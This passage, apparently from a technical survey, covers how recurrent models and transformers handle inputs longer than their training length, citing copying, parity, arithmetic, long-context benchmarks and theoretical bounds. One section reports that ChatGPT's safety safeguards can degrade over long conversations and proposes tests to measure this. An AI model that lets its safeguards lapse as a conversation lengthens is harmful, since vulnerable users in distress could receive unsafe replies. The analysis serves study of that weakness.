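Repeating state passing with A and the weights that compute Δ_t frozen could distinguish between the accounts. If the model still reached 128,000 tokens, training on realistic states would be enough without any direct change to the decay. If it did not, state passing probably works by changing the decay. A second experiment could rescale A and compare the states at 64,000 tokens with those at 2,000. If unfamiliar states are the problem, perplexity should recover only when the two sets of states become similar.

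### Copying and the size of the state

Even a state that never drifts can hold only a limited amount of information. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a recurrent model needs about L log₂ D bits of state to copy random strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. With fewer bits, different strings lead to the same state, and the model can copy at most one of them correctly. A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the input.

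In experiments from early 2024, they found failures far below this limit. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters, along with a smaller LSTM, on strings of up to 50 tokens. As strings grew past 50 tokens, the share that Mamba and the LSTM copied perfectly dropped to zero almost immediately. The transformers' share fell more gradually, and one with a modified form of ALiBi was almost perfect at 1,000 tokens. A string of 51 random letters takes about 240 bits, a tiny part of Mamba's state, so lack of room can't explain the drop.

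These models may fail past their training length partly because they reach states they didn't encounter in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a small Mamba-2 to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens and tested it at 300. State passing during training raised its accuracy per character from 27% to 47%.

In another experiment, Jelassi and colleagues varied how much the model has to store. The model receives a sequence and a short key, and has to find the key in the sequence and output what comes next. If the key comes last, the model has to store the whole sequence, since the key could match any part of it. If the key comes first, the model can store just the key and check for a match as it reads the sequence. After training on sequences of up to 30 tokens, the recurrent models did badly on longer ones when the key came last. When it came first, they generalised perfectly and did better than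 transformers with ordinary ALiBi or no position encoding.

Jelassi and colleagues found the same weakness in language models trained on ordinary text. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. In phone books of 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters found the right number more often than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Mamba's perplexity was slightly better than that of Pythia models of similar size, so perplexity did not reveal the weakness.

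Tests that use ordinary text can overstate how much a model remembers, because the model can guess some words without having stored them. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words, the largest Mamba model copied none of the 300-token strings correctly. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) controls for guessing by measuring accuracy with and without the original passage. It applies this test to DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, before and after fine-tuning on copying, and compares the results with softmax attention.

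Transformers also have trouble copying. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can't copy every binary string of up to five bits if its position encoding depends only on distance. Two layers with rotary encoding can, which suggests that training steers deeper models away from copying by position. Copying by matching content is unreliable when tokens repeat. In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, the best transformer's accuracy began to fall when a string contained the same run of five tokens twice. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) analyses this problem and constructs a two-layer transformer that solves it with positional information.

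*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a state-space model needs a state of at least N log M bits for a task called selective copying, enough to store N items with M possible values each. A transformer needs working memory that grows with the length of the whole context. The paper also constructs small models that combine the two designs and use memory efficiently on several such tasks.

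### Small memories that have to last

Parity needs only one bit of memory, but the model has to keep that bit exact for the whole sequence. If a state shrinks by 1% at each step, 85% of it remains after 16 steps and 53% after 64. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, Li and Lu (2026) trained several designs on parity and on counting modulo 3 with sequences of 16 symbols, then tested them on up to 64. They report that simple recurrent networks with exact state changes generalised perfectly, while Mamba became less accurate as length increased. This is weak evidence because the study is small and describes its own model inconsistently. According to the abstract, the model is nearly 100% accurate on the longer modulo-3 sequences, but the list of contributions puts it among those whose accuracy falls with length.

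*Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) reports results on much longer sequences. Its network learned to keep a running sum modulo 10 from sequences of 5 to 20 digits and then processed streams of two million. Six of ten training runs had perfect accuracy throughout. The other four followed rules that were wrong but consistent. Accuracy in one of those four fell to 67.6% at about 2,700 tokens and stayed there, so a test that stopped at 100 times the training length would have missed the drop.

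### Giving the model an external memory

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) extends the limit on copying to any task where the number of likely answers keeps growing with the size of the problem, such as addition or sorting. When a recurrent model begins its answer, all the information it has about the problem is in its state. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, so the model can give at most 2^b different answers reliably. A scratchpad doesn't remove the limit, because the model can use its notes only through the same state. The error rate on random additions therefore approaches 100% as the numbers get longer.

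An answer may have to be very long before the theorem applies. The 130-million-parameter Mamba in the experiments has a state of about 590,000 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold an answer of about 2.8 million digits. The theorem rules out a model that succeeds at every length, but it doesn't explain why a model fails on 20-digit sums.

Malach and colleagues get around the limit by giving the model a memory outside its state. In their arithmetic experiments, the model can issue commands to move a pointer along the text and read the token there. They prove that with a similar tool that can also write, a simple learner can generalise to any length on any computable task, given the right training examples. That learner matches strings and copies rules from worked examples, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary neural-network training.

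The experiments do use ordinary training. Mamba learned long addition from worked examples that had up to 5 digits and included pointer commands, and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. For multiplication, the first number had up to 10 digits in training and the second had one or two. With a two-digit second number, Mamba was perfect even when the first had 1,000 digits. The LSTM and a related recurrent network were perfect up to 100 digits. Pythia reached only 12% accuracy at 14 digits, and a transformer that attends to the last 512 tokens reached 33% at 20.

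These are the best results from two random seeds after a search over training settings. Malach and colleagues also varied the training length for Mamba in a separate experiment, with five runs per setting. Results were most stable when the first number had up to 20 digits in training, with perfect accuracy up to 1,000 digits. Models trained on up to 5 or 10 digits were less reliable but improved with more training.

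Both transformers in this comparison used rotary encoding, which did poorly on longer inputs in the tests by Kazemnejad and colleagues, so a transformer with a different encoding might do better. The 512-token transformer also has a fixed-size memory, so its result shows that such a memory doesn't guarantee generalisation.

Malach and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When Mamba had to write the sum directly, or pass both numbers to a calculator in a single command, it was perfect at 5 digits but generalised little or not at all to longer numbers. When it had to predict the pointer's readings instead of receiving them, it did badly even at 5 digits. Repeated access to the memory was therefore essential. The worked examples were essential too, and because they contain the whole procedure for long addition, someone has to know how to solve the task first, as with scratchpads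 for transformers.

Mamba and Pythia, each with 1.4 billion parameters, learned to fix a simple bug in programs of up to 16 functions. Some of the worked examples came from an existing language-model agent, so nobody had to write out a procedure for those. When trained on the agent's examples, Pythia did better on small programs, fixing over 90% of them. Mamba did better on programs larger than those in training, provided its examples showed how to run the code and fix a few files at a time. It failed on large programs when the examples showed how to print every file and then make all the changes at once.

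## Pretrained language models on long inputs

Several companies now offer language models with a context window of a million tokens, the maximum input length the software accepts. A model's accuracy can fall well before the window is full, for at least three reasons. The input may be longer than any sequence in the model's training. It may be within the training length, but training may have included too few sequences that long for the model to learn much from them. Or the longer input may come with a longer task, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that is 99% accurate at each step, regardless of input length, completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366).

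### Finding passages in a million tokens

Developers often report results on MRCR v2, a retrieval test. The input is a long artificial conversation in which the user asks for the same thing several times, such as a poem on some topic. The model must then reproduce the reply to one of these requests, for example the third. The table gives scores on the version with eight matching requests.

| Model | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs |
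|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% at 1M tokens |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128K | 26.3% at 1M |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256K | 78.3% at 1M |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% at 512K–1M |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256K | 32.2% at 1M |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256K–512K | 73.8% at 512K–1M |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% at 256K–512K | 96.3% at 512K–1M |

The Sonnet score comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, the Gemini scores from R&D World, and the GPT-5.4 score from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). All Things How gives the figures for the two Opus models, citing Anthropic's system card, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last two rows. Developers reported most of these scores themselves, and their test settings may differ. The Decoder, for instance, gives 76% instead of 78.3% for Opus 4.6.

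Still, settings alone are unlikely to explain differences this large. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed most of the time on inputs longer than half a million tokens. By September, GPT-6 Astra almost never did. The best models now rarely fail, at least at this kind of retrieval. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 17 November.

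Progress has not been steady, though. Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on programming tests but much worse on retrieval, at both 256,000 and a million tokens. Both models have a million-token window, so window size is a poor guide to accuracy within it. A small window can also hide poor performance on longer inputs. GPT-5.2 looked nearly perfect on retrieval tests, but *Long Context Benchmarks* points out that its window ended at 256,000 tokens. The decline beyond that length became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million.

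Some recent results come from tests that require more than finding a passage. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of links between the points of a network, and the model has to follow them. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives Google's score for its November 2026 model as 95.2% on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), a start-up's December announcement, claims 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and reasoning tasks. It also reports 68% on LongBench V2, so a high score on one long-input benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

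### How developers extend the window

To extend a model's window, developers first rescale the position encoding and then continue training on long documents.

The rotary encoding rotates some pairs of numbers in each query and key quickly and others slowly. Suppose the training length is 32,000 tokens. A pair that turns by 1 radian per token makes about 5,000 full turns over that distance, so every angle occurs in training. A pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token makes about half a turn. At a distance of 128,000 tokens it would make about two turns, passing through angles that never occurred in training.

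Dividing every position by 4 solves this problem, because the slow pair again makes at most half a turn. But neighbouring tokens then differ by only a quarter of the rotation the network learned to use, which makes them harder to tell apart. Some methods therefore change only the slow pairs. Further training lets the weights adjust to the new encoding and the larger number of tokens.

This further training also raises the training length. *K2-Horizon*'s largest model finished its training on sequences of 512,000 tokens, so if it does well at 500,000, that isn't length generalisation. A model with a rescaled encoding and no further training is an intermediate case, because its weights have never processed such long inputs but someone chose the rescaling for the new length. When a developer doesn't publish its training lengths, outsiders can't tell whether a low score near the end of the window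 reflects too little training at that length or none.

Developers can also keep the input short. When a session exceeds the context window, Codex, OpenAI's coding software, has summarised the earlier work, which can lose details such as why a fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental option that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. A session can then be much longer than the input the model processes at once.

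### Learning new rules from long documents

Language models find a passage in a long input more easily than they learn from it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test whether models can learn new material from their input and apply it. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of documents, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. Without the documents, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%.

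The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. An answer counts only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the checklists have 16.6 items on average. A model that met each item 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them only about 17% of the time.

All the models solved fewer tasks as the input grew, at both high and low reasoning effort. Opus 4.5 declined the most, dropping by over 20% between inputs of less than 15,000 tokens and the longest group. Dou and colleagues describe that group as 120,000 tokens or more, but elsewhere they give the longest input in the benchmark as 65,000. Either one figure is wrong or they counted tokens differently for each.

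The decline could be due to the type of task alone, because the longer inputs came with different tasks. In the hardest category, where the model has to infer laws from data or work within a simulated environment, the models solved only about 12% of the tasks. The inputs in that category averaged 16,700 tokens, about twice as many as in the category on specialist knowledge.

The types of error suggest that better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. For every model, more than half of the failed answers ignored something relevant in the documents, and at least 60% misapplied something (many did both). Higher-scoring models tended to ignore less, but misapplication was about equally common in all ten models.

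### The same problem in a longer input

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separated length from difficulty by adding irrelevant material to short problems. The facts came first, then up to 30,000 tokens of filler, then the question. There were four kinds of problem: adding three out of 50 listed variables, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. Most experiments used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B (with a context window of 128,000 tokens) and Mistral-7B (32,000).

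The researchers also separately asked the models to repeat the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama did this without error for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

Replacing the essays with blank spaces generally reduced the losses, but substantial ones remained. In one problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46, and the task is to find x3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, then replied that it couldn't find x3 because it had no value for x2.

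Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, with no filler and with 30,000 masked filler tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
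| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

With masking, the model attends to the same tokens as in the short problem, so its attention cannot spread over the filler. The only difference is that the question is 30,000 positions further from the facts. Such long distances are rare in training, even when the training sequences are long. A sequence of 32,000 tokens contains 31,999 pairs one position apart, but only 2,000 pairs 30,000 positions apart. Du and colleagues connect their result with work by An and others (2024), who attribute models' failure to use their full context windows to an uneven distribution of positions in training.

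But distance can't be the only cause. In another experiment, the spaces came first and the facts came directly before the question, so the distance between facts and question stayed the same. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Here attention could spread over the spaces. A run of 30,000 spaces is also unlike ordinary text, which may explain some of the drop. The paper's title attributes the drop to length alone, but the two experiments support the more specific claim that extra tokens to attend to and greater distance each lower accuracy without the other.

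The larger models in the study lost much less. With spaces as filler, GPT-4o's biggest loss on any task was 8.5 points and Gemini 2.0's was 11. Both still had perfect scores on adding variables, and Gemini's mathematics score rose. The results for Claude are hard to trust, because two of the four tasks have identical rows of numbers and the multiple-choice score drops to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is a poor guide to how large the effect is in current models.

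The researchers also had the model first copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler. Mistral could therefore find the facts among the filler, but could solve most of the problems only after the filler was removed. The method depends on accurate retrieval, which is easy when all the facts are together at the start and harder when they are scattered through a document.

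### Long tasks with a known procedure

Real tasks often get longer by adding steps, which brings in the compounding of errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

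H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693 steps at the same rate. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. To test how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues gave them a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

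The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would have taken about 69 turns. The researchers also measured each update separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell over successive turns, so the errors were not just accumulating at a constant rate.

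As the turns go on, the input gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these two effects by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate. When every past answer was correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When the researchers put more errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the largest models. Length can't explain this second effect, which they call self-conditioning, because the number of turns was the same. They suggest that it arises because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

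Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every past answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get answers right instead of continuing the pattern, or because their software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. In models that don't reason first, removing the earlier turns from the input also reduced self-conditioning.

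Reasoning also let models do many more steps within one turn. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini's to about one in 540. But the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, so a model can add them in groups. These figures may overstate how many steps the models could complete if each step needed the result of the previous one.

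### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first expresses suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

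The statement includes no measurements and doesn't establish that length is the cause. Other things also change over a long conversation. The user may reveal their intentions gradually or keep pressing for an answer, and the model's replies become part of its input. If something like self-conditioning also affects safeguards, one bad reply could make another more likely at any length. This is only a possibility, since keeping a running total is very different from talking to someone in distress.

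A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for detecting risks that emerge over a conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company says that an updated GPT-5 is over 95% reliable in "longer, more challenging conversations". These conversations are both longer and harder, so the figure doesn't show how much length matters apart from difficulty. Its meaning also depends on what was measured. If 95% were the chance of a safe reply to each message, independently of the others, a conversation with 20 risky messages would have only about a 36% chance of containing no failures.

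A controlled test could put the same final message after neutral conversations of different lengths and measure how often the safeguards fail. A second test could keep the length fixed and vary whether the model's earlier replies had broken the rules. If failures didn't rise with length but did rise when earlier replies had broken the rules, shortening the conversation would help only by removing those replies.

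## Theorems about when transformers extend to longer inputs

Transformers trained on short examples fail at longer parity and addition problems but succeed at longer versions of some other tasks. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained a transformer to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it handled sequences of 100 almost perfectly. They conjecture that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short program in a language called RASP-L can solve.

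Later researchers turned the conjecture into theorems. These theorems cover idealised learners instead of gradient descent, the usual training method, which makes many small changes to a network's weights to reduce its errors on a sample of data. (For linear dynamical systems there are guarantees for algorithms that people can run.)

### Programs for a transformer

RASP is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. A line of RASP can transform each token separately or combine information from several tokens, as attention does. Programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

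RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP that leaves out operations a transformer could perform in principle but would probably not learn. Its numbers are small integers. A program can compare two positions or step from one to the next, but it can't do arithmetic on them, such as halving a position to find the middle of the input. Zhou and colleagues argue that a position encoding learned for such arithmetic on 20 tokens would probably stop working at 50.

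The conjecture requires that a single transformer can solve the task at every length, that the solution has a simple RASP-L program, and that the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. On the counting task, for example, the model did not generalise at all when all the training sequences had the same length.

A simple model behind the conjecture is a learner that returns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its data. This is a case of the learner that ranks rules by complexity. Parity is not simple by this measure, although in most programming languages it is a short loop that flips one bit. RASP-L has no loops, and adding up all the bits instead requires numbers that grow with the input.

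Zhou and colleagues wrote short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying strings without repeated tokens. Transformers generalised on all four tasks. After training on strings of up to 40 tokens, they copied strings of 50 different tokens perfectly. Models trained on strings of at most ten symbols identified the most frequent of 52 possible symbols in strings of 60 with a median accuracy of 50%. The researchers found no simple programs for addition, parity or copying strings made of two symbols, and transformers did not generalise on these tasks.

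Changing a task and predicting the effect tests the conjecture better than the seven tasks do, because they are few and earlier work had already shown that some of them were easy or hard. For addition, the researchers put a marker before each digit, so that the model could match digits without arithmetic on positions. They also reversed the answer, so that each carry depended only on digits already written. Most models trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible chain of carries. With the markers but the usual digit order, which needs a longer program, no model could do this until the training data contained more long carries.

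The conjecture also correctly predicted that a scratchpad can hurt performance. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the researchers designed a scratchpad that looks natural to a person but needs a longer RASP-L program than the task itself, and accuracy fell. These tests cover fairly small increases in length, often from about 40 to 50 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues claim only that RASP-L is useful for prediction, not that trained networks contain these programs. Its predictions of failure are less certain than its predictions of success, because not finding a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) shows that the limits depend on the design. It gives solutions to parity, addition and copying that repeat a RASP-L program, and trains transformers that repeat their layers as many times as the problem requires. These transformers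 generalised better than the baseline models.

### The formal version

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with a precisely defined class of functions. It defines a limit transformer, a mathematical object that works on inputs of every length. The limit transformer describes what a series of ordinary transformers with increasing context lengths might have in common, and is not itself trained.

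A limit transformer's position vectors must repeat after a fixed number of positions, and any other effect of position on attention must depend only on the distance between tokens and vanish beyond a fixed distance. The model can therefore pick out every third token or the previous token, but not the token exactly halfway back.

The learner in their theorem works as follows. For each length n, it takes all the transformers with context length n that give the right output on every input of length up to n/2. It then chooses a transformer T_n whose complexity R is almost as low as possible:

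R(T_n) ≤ 1/n + inf R(T)

The infimum (the greatest lower bound) is over all the transformers that passed. R increases with the number of layers and heads, the precision of the numbers and the size of the weights, and includes a penalty on attention that depends only on position. If a limit transformer with the two restrictions can compute the target function, R stays bounded as n grows, and for every n above some length N₀, T_n is correct on all inputs up to length n.

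The proof relies on the fact that only finitely many algorithms fall below a given complexity. Each incorrect one makes a mistake on some input. Once the training inputs are long enough that every incorrect algorithm makes a mistake on at least one of them, the learner can choose only a correct one.

Huang and colleagues use a language called C-RASP to find out which tasks the theorem covers. Its programs count tokens and compare the counts. A program can check whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s by counting both and comparing the totals. Another can check whether a string contains *ab* by marking every *b* that directly follows an *a* and checking whether there is at least one mark. Every C-RASP program has an equivalent limit transformer, so the learner will eventually generalise on any task with such a program.

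Parity provably has no C-RASP program. A C-RASP program can test whether one count is larger than another, but not whether a count is odd. It can test whether a position is odd, since position vectors may repeat every two steps. It can therefore check whether a string of *a*s has even length, but not whether a string of *a*s and *b*s contains an even number of *a*s.

Copying arbitrary strings is also impossible for a limit transformer with the two restrictions. Suppose Alice has the first half of an input and Bob has the second half. Because attention can depend on position only in limited ways, the tokens in Alice's half fall into a fixed number of groups. If Alice sends Bob one summary per group, he can work out everything the network computes on his half. The summaries take a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is too few for copying. For 1,000 random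 bits, a count takes about ten bits, but an exact copy takes 1,000. A similar argument rules out addition.

The theorem does apply to copying by lookup, which works when no token repeats. But with a fixed vocabulary, a string without repeats can't have more tokens than the vocabulary, so the guarantee covers this task only up to that length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C*-RASP, which gives guarantees under an idealised learner when the vocabulary grows too.

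The theorem implies that on parity and copying, the complexity of the learner's choices grows without limit, so those choices never settle on one algorithm. It doesn't prove that a transformer will fail on these tasks at twice the training length. Huang and colleagues can derive failure only by letting the test length grow arbitrarily faster than the training length.

Their experiments nevertheless agree with the predictions. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths of 101 to 150, counting a sequence as correct only if every output was right. The transformers generalised on all 13 of the 17 simple formal languages that had C-RASP programs, and failed on the other four. For one of those four, the task is to decide whether the last letter other than *e* in a string of *a*s, *b*s and *e*s is a *b*. A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory for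 this, but the task has no C-RASP program. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this result to explain why transformers keep making occasional mistakes on FlipFlop, a similar memory task from earlier work.

Huang and colleagues chose their training settings by trying increasingly complex ones until a model did well on inputs nearly twice the training length. Their successes show that suitable settings exist, but not that someone training a model in the ordinary way would find them.

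Their theoretical learner is also much more powerful than gradient descent. It receives every possible input up to length n/2, fits them perfectly and searches all possible weights for a solution of almost minimal complexity. Gradient descent works from a sample and may stop at a worse solution. Standard training has no explicit penalty on attention by position, though the researchers argue that the usual random starting weights keep the penalised quantity small in wide networks. The theorem covers learned absolute position encodings and no encoding, so it doesn't apply directly to the rotary encoding used in most language models.

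### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues prove that N₀ exists but give no way to calculate it. Izzo and colleagues look for a length N with a stronger property. If two limit transformers of bounded size give nearly the same output on all inputs up to length N, they must also do so on all longer inputs.

The method replaces a long input with a short one that has almost the same effect on the two networks being compared. For example, if a network's output depends only on the proportion of ones in a string, it gives the same output for a million bits with 300,000 ones as for ten bits with three ones. A 50-bit string can match any proportion to within 0.01. If two such networks agree on all the short strings, they can't differ much on a long one. Tasks are hard to cover this way when the output depends on many features of the input, because the short string has to reproduce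 all of them at once.

For one-layer transformers with p bits of precision, Izzo and colleagues prove that it is enough to take

N = O(max{2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²}).

Here ε is the permitted difference in output, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the number of steps after which the position vectors repeat, |Σ| is the vocabulary size, and τ is the greatest distance at which position can affect attention directly. Halving ε quadruples the second term, and doubling the vocabulary size multiplies it by 64.

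The first term comes from rounding. The model multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length N, so if γ is the smallest gap between two different scores, a token below the top score gets at most N^(−γ) times the weight of a top token. Once this ratio is below 2^(−p), it rounds to zero and attention becomes an exact average over the top tokens. With 16 bits and a gap of 0.5, this takes 2³² tokens, about 4.3 billion. The researchers note that this can happen much sooner in practice. In a network trained to average every fifth token, they found almost no attention on the other tokens.

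Two-layer transformers may need far longer training inputs. In one task, the model must find earlier occurrences of the last k tokens and predict what followed them. A rough argument by Izzo and colleagues suggests that training on inputs of length (1/ε)^(ck²) is enough for this task, where c is a constant. If c were 1 and ε were 0.1, that length would be 10,000 tokens for k = 2 and a billion for k = 3.

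In the experiments, error rose with test length and then levelled off. The final level was lower after training on longer sequences and higher for tasks with a larger vocabulary, a longer period or a larger k. The theory predicts this pattern, but the answers in these tasks are averages or probabilities, which can be slightly off, whereas an answer on parity is either right or wrong.

The theorem applies to any learning procedure that finds a limit transformer of limited size that fits every string up to length N to within ε. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee either condition. For one-layer transformers, Izzo and colleagues also prove a version that requires only a small average error, but it assumes that short and long sequences have similar proportions of each token. Any bound needs some assumption of this kind, because otherwise the longer sequences could consist entirely of tokens that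 never occur in the shorter ones.

### A length that no algorithm can calculate

The bounds by Izzo and colleagues apply only to transformers with one or two layers, under extra restrictions. Yang and colleagues ask whether there is a bound for every C-RASP program. For a maximum program size c, they define the length complexity as the smallest n such that any two programs of size at most c that give different outputs on some string also do so on a string of length at most n. A learner that has the correct outputs for all strings up to that length can find the correct program by eliminating the others.

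They prove that no computable function gives an upper bound on this length for all c. The proof turns equations into C-RASP programs. For the equation x·y = z, they use strings such as

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY,

which contains two *x*s, three *y*s and six *z*s, and so represents 2 × 3 = 6. (The spaces are only for legibility, and the capitals are extra letters that help with checking.) A program can verify the form by counting. At every *y*, the number of *z*s minus the number of *Z*s must equal the number of *x*s, and at every *Y* the *z*s and *Z*s must be equal in number. Addition is easier to encode. By joining such pieces, Yang and colleagues can turn any polynomial equation into a program that accepts a string only if it encodes a solution in non-negative whole numbers.

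If someone had an algorithm for bounding the length complexity, they could find out whether an equation has a solution by calculating the bound for its program and testing every string up to that length. If the program rejected them all, it would agree up to the bound with a program that rejects every string. It would therefore reject all longer strings too, and the equation would have no solution. But mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations, so the bounding algorithm can't exist.

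The result already holds for programs with two layers of counting and for two-layer transformers that compute attention at higher precision as the input grows, with all other numbers at fixed precision. The extra precision matters because an even average over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which eventually rounds to zero at fixed precision.

A finite input length is always enough to tell programs of a given size apart, because there are only finitely many of them. The length is uncomputable in the sense that no general method can take a program size and return a sufficient length. Any computable formula for the length, even an exponential or a tower of exponentials, will therefore be too small for some program sizes.

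People can still find bounds for particular tasks and for smaller classes of programs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* gives them for one-layer programs and some two-layer ones. When a one-layer program compares the number of *a*s with the number of *b*s, the sufficient length grows only with the square of the largest constant the program may contain. The bounds by Izzo and colleagues don't conflict with the theorem either, because their two-layer model can't make the abrupt comparisons that C-RASP seems to need.

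The learner of Huang and colleagues eventually reaches the correct program for every task that C-RASP can express, even without a computable bound on the input length it needs. But no general test can confirm that it has seen long enough inputs.

Yang and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why trained transformers always get worse at some length. This is possible, but the proof gives little reason to expect that explanation to hold for ordinary tasks. Its hard cases are programs that encode equations, and parity has no C-RASP program at all.

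Real computers use fixed precision, and if a transformer also rounds to a fixed number of bits inside attention, a computable bound on the length does exist. Yang and colleagues prove that this bound is exponential in a polynomial of the precision, width and depth, and that some tasks need exponential length. For example, a one-layer transformer with about 20 bits of precision can represent the rule "accept if there are at least 2²⁰ *a*s", which agrees with "never accept" on every string shorter than 1,048,576 letters.

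*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gets a polynomial bound by measuring the length of compressed strings, in which a million *a*s can be written as one *a* and an exponent. The compressed examples are short, but an ordinary transformer would still have to process every letter of the original strings.

These results all assume a learner that is given every string up to some length and can search every program or network of limited size. Gradient descent with fewer examples still faces the worst-case difficulty, but on a particular task its inductive bias might lead it to the correct rule from shorter inputs, without any guarantee.

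### Why agreement on short strings can be enough

Henry and colleagues directly prove a bound for fixed-precision transformers without position encodings, then extend it to account for the number of training examples. The target function must be one that such a transformer can compute. They call the transformer that computes it the teacher and the one being trained the student.

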